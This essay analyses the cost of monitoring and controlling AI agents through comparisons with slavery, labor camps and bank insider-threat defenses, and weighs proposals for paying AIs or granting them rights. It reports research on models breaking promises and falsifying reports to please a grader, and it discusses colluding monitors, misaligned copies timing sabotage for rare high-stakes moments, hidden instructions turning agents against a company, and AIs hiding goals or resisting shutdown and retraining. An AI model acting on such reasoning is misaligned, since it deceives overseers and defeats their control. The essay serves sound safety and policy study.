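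There are few public figures on what real monitors cost to run. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic reported that filters meant to stop people from getting help with dangerous weapons added 23.7% to the computing needed to run its model. A later version added far less. These filters look for misuse by people, so the figures give only a rough idea of what it costs to monitor agents for their own misbehavior.

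Anthropic also runs monitors built on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. The company therefore also has to pay for other safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

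### Work that nobody can check

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. A company can test a program thousands of times at almost no cost, but it may need a year to find out whether a marketing strategy was good, and even then it may not know how much of the result was luck. Such open-ended work resembles Fenoaltea's care-intensive work, which owners found hard to supervise.

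*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. With newer models and a second agent acting as chief executive, the shop did much better in Anthropic's offices. But at the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Anyone could check the accounts afterward, but good results with one group of customers had not shown that the agent would use good judgment with others. Today's models are more capable, but a company would still have to find out where their judgment fails.

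Keeping such work away from agents has a cost that doesn't appear in an oversight budget. Suppose an employee does a job for $200 and an agent could do it equally well for $10, but checking the agent's work would cost $250. The company gives the job to the employee because using the agent would cost $260 in total. It spends nothing on oversight but pays $190 more than it would if it could trust the agent.

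Nobody seems to have estimated this loss across a whole company, and it would be hard to do. Some open-ended jobs stay with people because agents do them badly, and better checking would not change that. Poor performance and difficulty of checking are also connected, because it is easier to train models on tasks that software can grade.

People can sometimes make work easier to check. One developer in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues suggested that if people took full responsibility for the tests, they would never need to look at the agent's code. Someone would still have to check that the tests captured what the customer wanted, so much of the human work would move from reading code to designing tests.

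### Checking the laboratories from inside

AI laboratories do most of the oversight of their own agents. Outside evaluators had usually tested a finished model shortly before its release, but in 2026 they began to work inside the laboratories' offices. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release could not have caught the problem that led OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Risk also depends on a laboratory's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every agent it runs.

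Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that the team had six people, with company equipment and workspace. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations that would work inside OpenAI.

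| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic cannot veto reports but can require redactions in set categories |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI must formally confirm what employees say before Apollo can publish it, unless Apollo can establish it independently |
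| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No published results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | First phase covers only that run |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics say the access OpenAI gave evaluators fell well short of the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. The evaluators cannot read the company's internal chat, and only some can talk to employees, mostly from an OpenAI-approved list. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to others, and said it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment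 Pilot with OpenAI* also says Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the program and the choice of evaluators, but thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work.

Both companies can ask for redactions, and evaluators can tell readers when these matter. The information Anthropic can ask to redact includes customer data and details of how its models are built. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This can stop attackers from exploiting a weakness, but it also means that readers learn about problems later.

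METR's November report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is an early example of redaction. METR published its conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore had to rely heavily on METR's judgment. Cotra warns that such judgments are hard to verify even without redactions, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control.

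### Who pays

Embedded evaluation is cheap for a large laboratory. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people will work inside OpenAI for four months, or two person-years of work. If we assume each specialist costs $400,000 a year, the total would be $800,000. Money is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for limiting access. OpenAI probably worries more about leaked secrets and interruptions to its staff.

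Transluce is not accepting payment from OpenAI for its six-week pilot because it wants to stay independent of the company it is checking. OpenAI provides computing, equipment and workspace, but Transluce has to fund its staff's time from elsewhere. People outside the business also paid for part of the slave patrols, but that was because planters wanted cheaper guards. If laboratories paid into a common fund and someone else chose the evaluators, that could protect the evaluators' independence without asking a nonprofit to cover the cost.

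Other costs fall on people who never agreed to them. Hugging Face had to deal with an attack by another company's agents. Governments will also have to pay if they want to check AI companies themselves. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this takes technical expertise and expensive institutions that governments are struggling to provide. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but in June 2026 the EU postponed the obligations for those systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type.

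## Where does the comparison hold for AI, and where does it break?

Buck Shlegeris thinks AI control should be compared to a bank making it hard for its tellers to steal, not to slavery. He argues that helping a slaveholder prevent escapes was immoral, but a bank does nothing wrong by checking the tills. In his view, stopping an AI from misusing its access has about as much to do with AI rights as bank security has with human rights. He would like AI companies to pay their AIs and guard against theft, as a decent employer does with people.

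The choice of comparison matters for both the moral question and the expected cost of control. Banks guard against their staff without fearing that tellers will revolt, so if AI agents resemble tellers, controlling them might stay cheap and routine.

### What a bank has that a planter lacked

AI developers already use the comparison. In June, Google DeepMind (2026) published a plan for treating untrusted agents as cautiously as an employee who might be disloyal. Rohin Shah, who leads its safety and alignment team, says in Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself* (2026) that the plan borrows a lot from existing defenses against malicious employees, but that "AI is systematically different from humans".

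*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) examines which of those defenses would work on AI. Before hiring, an employer checks a person's identity, record and references. The nearest equivalent for a model is to test it and review documents on how its developer built it. After hiring, the employer looks for odd behavior, such as someone copying far more files than the job requires, and software can watch an AI agent in the same way. Kelly (2025), who had a career in the FBI, describes a similar combination of vetting and monitoring in *Control & Computer Security* and stresses that security always means giving up some convenience.

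Planters and camp commanders also had to give people tools and some freedom of movement to get work out of them, and could not see everything they did. But bank tellers chose their job and can leave it, so most who hate it resign instead of staying to plot. They would also lose their wages if caught. Henderson's *Treating Your Agents as Insiders* puts the share of employees who are insider threats below 0.1%, whereas nearly everyone in a labor camp wanted to get out.

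Shlegeris himself notes that AI is in one way harder to secure than a bank. In *Comparing risk from internally deployed AI*, he contrasts how a company like Facebook handles its users and its engineers. Users are numerous but need little access, so fixed automatic barriers can keep them from reading other people's messages. Engineers need broad access, but they are few enough that colleagues can review each other's code and approve sensitive commands. AI agents doing engineering work may need an engineer's access and also outnumber the people available to check them.

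Shlegeris expects that agents will need broad access to do their jobs, but says he is not sure. One commenter on his post guessed that a company could get at least 80% of the benefit with no more than 20% of the access. Another noted that an AI, unlike a person, would not quit a job that meant repeating one step a thousand times and asking permission each time. If they are right, companies could divide work among agents with very narrow permissions, which would be cheaper than watching agents with broad ones.

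Matthew Barnett, who favors legal rights for AIs, has a different objection to the bank comparison. If an AI has no rights, almost anything it does to gain independence counts as misconduct, just as an escaped prisoner breaks the law by leaving even if he only wants to live quietly. Shlegeris conceded that the complaint was fair. By "breaking laws" he means doing what would be a crime if a human did it, and he includes an AI copying itself out of the company without permission. He would want developers to get an AI's consent before using its labor, but does not expect them to.

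The bank comparison holds better for the methods of control than for the worker's position. A bank needs much less security because its tellers are free to resign. An AI company cannot count on that, so it depends on training to produce agents that don't want to steal or leave.

### Are AIs cheaper to control than people?

Salib and Goldstein claim in their Windfall Trust post that advanced AIs are harder and more expensive to surveil and punish than people. They explain the problem with punishment in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). An AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is worth much less to the owner than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%, so the owner will want to switch off or retrain any misaligned system, however it behaves. If the AI already expects this, threatening to switch it off or retrain it adds no deterrence, just as a further penalty means little to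 someone already facing execution.

If they are right, random checks would not deter such an AI, and the company would have to inspect every risky action before it took effect. In the earlier example of an owner checking a worker's tasks, inspecting every task cost twenty times as much as deterrence.

A company can shut down an AI for being misaligned only if it knows the AI is misaligned. A system that hides its aims might keep working for months, and it would lose that time if caught. The threat of shutdown can therefore discourage open misbehavior. It also discourages honesty, because an AI that admits to unwanted goals faces the same penalty as one caught stealing.

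Other researchers think AIs are much easier to control than people. A developer can decide everything an AI sees, record everything it does, run the same test thousands of times, restore it to an earlier state and retrain it. The cost of control is also spread over many copies. Spending $50 million to make one employee perfectly reliable would be absurd, but for a model that runs as a million agents, the same amount comes to $50 per agent.

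AI agents are clearly easier to record than people. The Stasi needed a large staff and even more informers to learn part of what East Germans said, whereas a computer can log every word an agent writes. But somebody still has to interpret the logs, which can take a lot of labor because agents already write far more than their human colleagues could read. An AI may also act on a belief that it never writes down.

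Testing is cheaper too, and developers can run tests that an employer could not. As Kelly notes, tempting a person to commit a crime raises problems of entrapment and constitutional rights. A developer can leave a fake password in front of a model ten thousand times and count how often the model takes it. But capable models sometimes recognize a test and change their behavior, so repeating the test may add little to what the first trial showed.

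Human prisoners were dangerous partly because they remembered how their captors treated them, learned from failed escapes and told others. A developer can erase an AI's memories and lessons by resetting it, provided it has not saved notes or copied itself elsewhere. But an AI can also learn from its training data, which Martin and Mercer point out may have included every known case of a human insider.

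### Training an AI's motives

The biggest difference is retraining. Masters could frighten or reward people but had no reliable way to change what those people wanted. AI developers try to do that with their models, and if they succeeded completely, they would need few guards.

So far, training shapes motives imperfectly. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model that had no safety training and were saved at different points in its reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, an automated grader scores the model's work. A model might learn to do good work or to do whatever it thinks the grader wants, and the two look the same as long as the grader rewards good work.

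To separate them, Højmark and colleagues trained copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse. In one test, the model then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its coding task.

| Version of the model | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
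|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, gave a similar pattern. Tests of trivial matters, such as which quotation marks to use in code, did too, but the increase was clear on some and uncertain on others. Højmark and colleagues also checked their method on models they had trained to please one particular party. It usually identified the right party, but on three of four tests a model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader.

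These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the percentages do not show how often released products break promises. But they show that training can produce a model that behaves like the field hands Olmsted saw, who worked while the overseer was near and stopped when he rode away. Such a model is easy to control where the grading is good. The late version kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed honesty earned the reward, which suggests that it had something to lose after all. A model like this becomes dangerous where nobody can check its work, or where it concludes that nobody is checking.

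More training may not fix this. A model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward gets the same score as one whose goal is to do good work, so training doesn't favor the second. Penalizing a bad answer might just teach the model more about the grader.

For now, the evidence mostly favors the view that AIs are cheaper to control. They work without pay and can be tested over and over, and most of the trouble they cause does not look like rebellion. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind treats its own AI agents like rogue employees* reports that in a million coding tasks at the company, most flagged problems came from overzealous agents rather than malicious ones. Salib comes close to agreeing in AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025). He says total control was probably fine for a model like GPT-4.5 but becomes riskier as developers become less sure of winning, because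 it gives the AI a reason to find ways around it. The claim that AIs cost more to control is best understood as a prediction about systems that can recognize tests and plan ahead. Nobody has yet estimated the cost on either side of the comparison.

### Guards whose price falls

The Gulag had trouble expanding its guard force because few people wanted the job, but a company can start a thousand software monitors as quickly as a thousand AI agents. The monitors also get cheaper as the price of computing falls.

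Cheaper computing lowers the dollar cost of guarding AI, but not necessarily its cost relative to the work being guarded. If a monitor costs a tenth as much as the agent it watches, halving the price of computing halves both costs, and monitoring still adds 10% to the cost of the agent. That percentage could rise if smarter agents needed smarter monitors.

As in the historical cases, some AI work is much harder to check than other work, however cheap the monitors are. Overhead will therefore depend less on their price than on how much of the work they can check.

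### AI systems that monitor other AI systems

Using one AI to check another is delegated guarding, and it appeals to companies for the same reasons that drivers appealed to planters. The guard costs little, is always present and knows the work.

Many of the conditions that turned human delegates against their rulers are absent for an AI monitor. It has no family among the agents it watches and does not socialize with them. A developer can keep it from exchanging messages with them except through the work it inspects, and can erase its memory after each task. The developer can also plant fake sabotage to see whether the monitor raises the alarm, whereas a planter had no comparable way to test his driver's loyalty.

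For AI, common origin takes the place of kinship. If the monitor and the agent are copies of the same model, they may have the same unwanted goal without ever communicating. A commenter on Shlegeris's post observed that your accountant and your electrician would struggle to agree on a plan to rob you, but would find it much easier if they shared one brain and only pretended to be separate people.

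One solution is to monitor the agents with a weaker model that the developer trusts, perhaps because it is not capable enough to carry out a secret plan. Henderson explains that this works only while the weaker model is close enough in capability to follow what the stronger one is doing. Masters sometimes knew less than their craftsmen too, but the craftsmen's skills did not grow the way AI capabilities do with each new release. If the agents become too capable for the monitor, the company can slow them down, make them explain their work in simpler steps, or keep them away from jobs the monitor cannot follow, but each of these measures gives up some of the stronger model's value.

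Martin and Mercer suggest using models from different vendors to check each other. This resembles the Barbadian planters' use of separate armed groups with different reasons to fight for them. But the models may have learned from much of the same text, so their mistakes may overlap.

Adding monitors helps much less when they miss the same attacks. Suppose each monitor misses 20% of attacks. If their mistakes are independent, two monitors together miss only 4% and three miss 0.8%. But if each still misses 20% overall, and 15% of attacks are of a kind that every monitor misses, two together miss about 15.3%, and adding more can't bring the figure below 15%. A company can easily buy more monitors, but it needs ones that fail in different ways.

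The monitor also needs watching, because an AI that approves every other AI's work would be in much the same position as the Mamluks.

### Copies that fail together

Much of what made revolt hard was bringing people together, as helots did on a mountain and Jamaican rebels did at prayer meetings, and persuading them to take the risk. This also gave the authorities many chances to hear of the plan. Salib and Goldstein suggest that this difficulty may disappear with AI. They say that if millions of copies have identical goals and can coordinate, the copies are best described as a single decision-maker.

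Replacing people with copies of one model changes the kind of risk more than the average number of bad workers. A company of 1,000 people, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being dishonest, has one bad worker on average. So does a company that runs 1,000 copies of a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being misaligned. The first company will usually have none, one or two, and it can catch them, learn from them and improve its security. The second has a 99.9% chance of having no bad workers and a 0.1% chance of having 1,000 at once, so its safeguards may go untested until they have to stop every copy.

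Correlation can also help the guards. A company that catches one copy of a model learns about all of them, whereas planters who caught one disloyal driver learned little about the others. If each attempt at sabotage has a 1% chance of detection and a hundred copies each try once, independently, the company has a 63% chance of catching at least one. A misaligned model that understood this would have a reason to wait for a rare, high-stakes opportunity. The company may therefore do best to spend its monitoring budget on the few actions that could do irreversible damage.

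Catching one copy helps only if the company acts. Another commenter on Shlegeris's post pointed out that dismissing one of 100 software developers removes 1% of the team, while any fix for a flawed model affects all 100 agents that run on it. A company that depends on the model for most of its work would have a strong motive to call the incident a glitch and keep using it. Planters had a milder form of this motive when they limited prosecutions after the Jamaica revolt to get people back to work.

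The comparison also holds for shocks. An invading army gave the helots an opportunity and an ally, and an outside attacker could do the same for AI agents. Martin and Mercer note that someone might insert hidden instructions that make a company's AI act against it. Instructions that work on one copy are likely to work on the rest, so one attacker could turn the company's whole AI workforce against it.

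### Who bears the damage

The public paid for much of the guarding of enslaved people in America. So far, AI companies pay for most of their own monitoring, and the public isn't required to serve on patrols for them. The damage from failed monitoring is the burden these companies can most easily shift to the public.

Salib and Goldstein argue that the law makes this worse. A company that shuts down a misaligned AI keeps the whole benefit. If the AI resists, police and perhaps soldiers will side with the company, as federal marshals sided with slaveholders. The AI therefore has a reason to move against everyone who might intervene, not only its owner. Their argument depends on an AI capable of such a fight, which is far from the ordinary case of an agent that deletes a customer's files.

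Limited liability can leave a company with little reason to buy safeguards that would benefit society as a whole. Suppose a company worth $10 billion has AI agents with a one-in-10,000 chance each year of doing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the company's own expected loss is only $1 million because it cannot lose more than it is worth. A safeguard that costs $20 million and halves the danger would reduce the total expected damage by $50 million, but the company's expected loss by only $500,000.

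Whether this historical mechanism applies depends on who would bear the harm. A company will guard its own trade secrets carefully without being told to, but it has much less reason to guard against harm to strangers. Martin and Mercer note that nobody has settled who is accountable when an AI causes such harm.

### What watching AI could do to the people nearby

Agents work through people as well as computers. Martin and Mercer describe an AI that persuades a manager to give it more access by claiming that it cannot do its job otherwise. A careful company would therefore want to monitor conversations between agents and staff, which also means monitoring the staff. The same software can flag unusual behavior by agents or staff.

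Guarding AI does not require the mass participation that shaped slave societies. The American South needed ordinary white men to ride in slave patrols at night and voters to accept censorship. A company can run monitoring systems in a data center without changing how its neighbors live, and nobody has to raise children to take part in the guarding.

The greater danger may be that AI control needs so little human labor. Rulers who wanted to watch everyone used to need thousands of people, who could slack, take bribes or refuse. AI monitors can read nearly all electronic messages without those people, and a government could use monitors built for agents on citizens. Guarding caused distortion in the historical cases because it took so much labor, while AI could cause it by removing the limit that the need for labor used to set. Rules that confine monitoring to agents' own actions would reduce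 this danger, though they would leave gaps where people and agents work together.

### Could control be a temporary stage?

Spartans and planters expected to hold their workers indefinitely, but Ryan Greenblatt, Shlegeris's colleague at Redwood Research, sees AI control as temporary. He doubts that people will rely heavily on controlled AIs for more than 20 years, and his default guess is closer to two. During that time, controlled AIs could help researchers work out how to build systems that reliably accept correction, or society could deliberately hand power to AIs it had built with great care. Shlegeris adds that control costs more than alignment would, so companies will drop it once they can choose an AI's goals directly.

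Barnett fears that people will be too slow to loosen their control over AIs. AIs that see no legal way to get what they want may conclude that they have to fight, and by then they may be stronger than their controllers. Greenblatt replies that AIs could be controlled at work without being controlled everywhere. Defense contractors monitor their staff closely, but the staff can do as they like on vacation. AIs that agree to similar terms could also have some freedom.

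History partly supports Barnett. Owners seldom gave up a profitable system of control, and those who benefited from it usually had the most say over when it ended. Shlegeris's economic argument is stronger for AI than it would have been for slavery, because an aligned AI would still work for the company, whereas a freed worker could leave. But a company can safely drop its safeguards only if it can tell that alignment has succeeded. The experiments by Højmark and colleagues show how hard this is to tell when a model optimizing for its grader's approval looks just like one that shares its developer's aims.

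Google DeepMind plans to grant an agent permissions gradually, based on its verified behavior, and compares this to a driving instructor with dual controls. This is a sensible way to find honest mistakes, since an agent that makes few errors on small jobs will probably make few on larger ones. It works less well against an agent that behaves well to gain more access. In Barbados, after more than a century without a slave revolt, the planter Robert Haynes still slept with his door open on the night the 1816 revolt began.

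Control has to work even if it is needed only for a short period. Greenblatt would use powerful AIs only if the chance that they have dangerous long-term goals is below 15%, and ideally lower. If a developer released five generations of models, each with an independent 15% chance of having such goals, the chance that at least one had them would be about 56%.

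## Would pay, bargains or rights for AIs lower the cost?

Some owners who could not watch skilled workers closely let them buy their freedom, because a worker with something to gain needed less guarding. Several writers similarly propose paying AIs, making deals with them, or letting them own property and sign contracts, so that even an AI with unwanted goals would have a reason to behave.

Incentives cost money too. They lower the total cost only if

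pay to AIs + cost of enforcing the deals < guarding saved + damage avoided + extra output

The main arguments for AI rights concern the damage avoided and the extra output. None of them estimates how much guarding rights would save.

### A game in which both sides attack

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein model humans and AIs as two players. The AIs have moderate power, which means they have some chance of escaping human control but cannot be sure of winning a conflict. Each side can attack the other or leave it alone. A human attack includes switching an AI off, retraining it or controlling it completely. An AI attack is anything that permanently stops people from pursuing their own goals.

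| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

AIs do better by attacking, whether or not humans attack. They get 1,000 instead of 0 if humans attack, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if humans don't. The same is true for humans, so both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if neither attacked. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers are illustrative, and the result depends on their ranking.

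It also depends on defining an attack broadly enough to include retraining, which companies do to their models all the time. The game leaves out smaller moves, such as an AI quietly doing poor work or asking for a different task. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other payoffs would give a different game. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest kind of game to escape.

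### Why a right not to be harmed may fail

One remedy would be a law against needlessly deleting AIs or changing their goals without consent, though companies could still make them work constantly. In the model, the law gives an obedient AI part of the 5,000 that humans gain by dominating it. If the AI receives 1,500, it does better by obeying than by attacking, which would bring it 1,000. Humans keep 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone, so neither side has a reason to act differently.

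A transfer works only within a narrow range. The AI needs more than 1,000 and humans need more than 3,000, so there must be more than 4,000 to share. If dominating the AI is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer satisfies both sides.

Salib and Goldstein also doubt that AIs would trust humans to honor such a right. Anything it gives AIs is something humans could otherwise take, so AIs would expect humans to cancel it once honoring it meant giving up a lot. If AIs were growing stronger, humans would have another reason to break the promise early, while they could still win.

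### What contracts would change

Trade can make both sides better off. If a buyer pays 3 for something she values at 6 and the seller values at 1, the buyer gains 3 and the seller gains 2. But if no court will enforce the deal, each does better by cheating, so they don't trade. With enforceable contracts, an AI could design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked. It would also need property rights, so that nobody could confiscate its earnings, and the right to sue people who damaged it, so that nobody could threaten it into a bad bargain.

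A contract in which humans and AIs promised not to attack each other would be useless, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein rely on many small trades instead. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth more than the 5,000 that either side would gain from a successful surprise attack.

That count ignores discounting, meaning that later gains are worth less because they are distant or may never arrive. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just require more trades, but it can defeat the argument altogether. If each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3,000. A rough rule is that trade beats an attack that is sure to succeed when

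yearly gain from trade ÷ yearly discount rate > gain from the attack

The discount rate includes the chance that the other side will end the relationship. At a rate of 5% a year, an AI would have to gain more than 250 a year from trade to pass up a prize of 5,000, and at 20% more than 1,000 a year. An AI that expected its company to replace it next year would have little reason to be patient, so a contract would have to protect it from replacement as well.

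Even with these rights, each side would want to attack if it expected the other to. Salib and Goldstein therefore suggest granting rights early, while AIs are still too weak to threaten anyone. Humans would be giving up the profit from controlling AIs, which would be good evidence that humans meant to cooperate.

They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomized experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. But these groups were all human, so we can learn little from them about a party that can copy itself or quickly become much stronger.

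Guarding would continue under this proposal. The rights would come with duties, such as telling regulators how an AI used its computing power and not improving itself without human oversight. AIs would have no general right to privacy or to copy themselves freely. Someone would have to check that they complied, but if AIs could lose their savings as punishment, random checks might deter them at far less cost than inspecting everything. This is probably the largest reduction in the cost of guarding that rights could bring, but it would apply only to AIs that value their savings more than what they would gain by breaking the rules.

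### When one side no longer needs the other

A much stronger party may have no reason to keep a bargain. Salib and Goldstein agree that rights would not restrain an AI that could defeat humanity while losing almost nothing and that gained nothing from trade. They think an AI would have to be extremely powerful for this to be true. If instead each side had an even chance of winning, and a war would destroy 20% of all resources, each could expect 40% from fighting. Both would prefer a peaceful division that gave each more than 40%.

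A peaceful deal could still be bad for humans. If the AIs' chance of winning rose to 90%, they could expect 72% from fighting and humans only 8%. A deal would still be possible, but it would leave humans with at most 28%.

People might still have something to sell even if AIs became better at every job. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She pays an accountant $300, because doing them herself would cost her $500 in lost work. Similarly, an AI short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers, even if it could do the work better with robots. But if it was short of energy, which people also need to live, it might prefer to take the energy and let them starve.

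Salib and Goldstein suggest keeping AIs from becoming too strong by limiting how far AIs may improve themselves and investing in defenses, such as a system that could cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. Both are forms of control and could be expensive.

### Would free AIs produce more?

Salib and Goldstein's second argument, in their Windfall Trust post, is about growth and applies even if AIs never threaten anyone. They describe four ways in which unfree labor holds an economy back:

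- **Effort.** An AI with goals of its own has little reason to work hard if its owner takes everything it earns.
- **Innovation.** It also has little reason to invent anything, and owners may oppose inventions that threaten their income, as American slaveholders opposed some labor-saving technology.
- **Allocation.** A company may keep its AI from the most valuable work. For example, OpenAI is unlikely to let its best models do research for Anthropic. An unpaid AI also sees no wages that would tell it where its work is worth most.
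- **Legal accountability.** Nobody can sue the AI or hold it to a promise, so the law can influence it only through its owner.

The post's historical examples compare output and don't measure spending on guards. Besides the Russian emancipation, the post mentions that East German energy workers were less than half as productive as West German ones. East Germans were not forced laborers, so this is better evidence about central planning than about forced labor. The post also notes that private plots covered about 3% of Soviet sown land but produced 40 to 60% of the country's food. Part of that gap arose because families used their plots mainly for vegetables and livestock, while collective farms grew most of the grain.

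Freedom did not always raise output either. In the American South, output fell after emancipation. The Russian evidence does support the argument in part, because harvests improved where landlords had been unable to commit to steady dues. An AI with its own goals might likewise work better if its company promised not to take more whenever the AI produced more.

The argument that pay would make AIs work harder looks weak for today's AIs. Claude wrote most of Anthropic's new code in May 2026 without being able to keep any earnings, because training can produce effort without wages. Companies also rent their models to almost anyone who pays, so prices already direct much of what AIs do. The accountability problem is more serious, but an AI with few assets, like a bankrupt company, could not pay for a large accident. The growth argument would be stronger if AIs developed their own goals and these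 affected how well they worked.

Even if rights raised growth, people might wait a long time to benefit. In the Windfall Trust post's scenario, AIs consume half of all resources, so people come out ahead only once the economy is more than twice as large as it would have been without AI rights. If rights added two percentage points to yearly growth, that would take about 35 years.

### Property as a common interest

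Salib and Goldstein's safety argument depends on people having something AIs want to buy. Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* makes an argument that would hold even if human labor became worthless. If AIs with property seized everything people owned, each AI would have to wonder whether its own property would be taken next. Others would stop working and investing, leaving less to buy.

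Assadi compares this to Alaska, which has roughly $1 trillion in wealth, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to take that wealth, and Alaska could not stop them. He thinks they refrain mainly because seizing it would destroy trust in property everywhere. He also cites the collapse of the Russian economy after the Bolsheviks seized industry and crops between 1918 and 1921, though Russia was also in a civil war at the time.

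The argument depends on three conditions. AIs must gain power slowly, because an AI that surpassed everyone in days would not need an economy. There must be many of them. They must also have some trouble coordinating, because AIs that acted as one would not need property law to protect them from each other.

The first condition depends on how quickly AI can improve itself. Assadi uses a model in which *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. Progress speeds up explosively if *r* is above 1 and gradually slows if it is below 1. Estimates of *r* vary widely. He puts the chance of an explosion at 5 to 10%, partly because companies could not build new chips fast enough to keep up with the software. He last edited the post in January 2026, so his estimate doesn't reflect later evidence.

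Assadi expects coordination to stay imperfect, since even rational parties hide information and cannot always commit to keeping their promises. But a company may run a million copies of one model, and if those copies share a goal, the second and third conditions may both fail.

People have also often taken one group's property while keeping their own secure. Assadi argues that expelling the Cherokee hurt the United States because other tribes stopped trusting its treaties. But white Americans still trusted their own land titles. When the country abolished slavery, it paid most slaveholders nothing, but the law still protected other kinds of property. AIs might likewise agree to take human property and leave each other's alone.

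Assadi replies that denying AIs rights would itself make the division between AIs and humans obvious. Slave revolts often led to indiscriminate killing, as in 1804, when Haiti's ruler Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the remaining French killed. If AIs had rights, some might form alliances with humans. The history of Barbados partly supports his view, since free men of color there fought beside the planters, but in Saint-Domingue many sided against the planters.

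He also thinks rights would encourage companies to solve alignment. A company could recover its training costs only if its AIs chose to share their wages, so it would try to build AIs that wanted to. However, it might train an AI to hand over its wages without making it safe in other ways.

### Barnett's case for freedom

Matthew Barnett considers AIs that have goals of their own but cannot yet overpower anyone. He argues that if admitting to such a goal leads to shutdown or retraining, they will hide it, and developers will respond with more surveillance, which gives the AIs more reason to hide. Barnett would let them own their labor and make contracts, so that an AI that wanted paperclips could earn money and buy them openly. He thinks this would cost little if AIs turned out to be aligned, because they could give their income to people. He would also keep some controls.

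Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected that by the same reasoning we could stop burglars from sneaking around by handing them our money. Whatever the laws are, some AIs will gain by breaking them. An AI with property might still profit from secretly starting a pandemic, since it cannot get sick. Byrnes thinks most people never look for such opportunities because they care about fitting in, and AIs may not care about that.

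Barnett replied that people with very different aims live together peacefully because institutions make cooperation worthwhile. He argued that most goals are easier to reach through trade than through crimes that could get an AI shut down.

Rights could remove an AI's motive for some violations, such as stealing computing time, but not for others. A company could then stop guarding against the first kind. It would still need its most expensive safeguards, because the remaining violations could include the most destructive ones.

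### Paying AIs to admit their goals

A company could start compensating its AIs before any law changed. In *Control, Cooperation and AI Welfare*, Kathleen Finlinson suggests offering an AI a choice between doing research as usual and revealing that it is misaligned. If it revealed this, it would stop working and receive something it wanted, such as time in a simulated environment or a promise to preserve it. Aligned AIs should turn the offer down because they want to do the research.

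In an invented example, a company has 1,000 separately trained models, of which 100 are misaligned. Half of the misaligned models accept the offer, and so do 1% of the others, by mistake. The company removes these 59 models, 50 of them misaligned. The share of misaligned models among the rest falls from 10% to about 5%. But the company cannot tell which ones they are, so it still has to monitor all 941, which costs almost as much as before.

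Finlinson is more excited about paying AIs for research, which might discourage them from deliberately underperforming. She notes that current AIs may not be strategic enough to test this convincingly. A very powerful AI might demand too much, so she recommends such deals mainly for weaker AIs.

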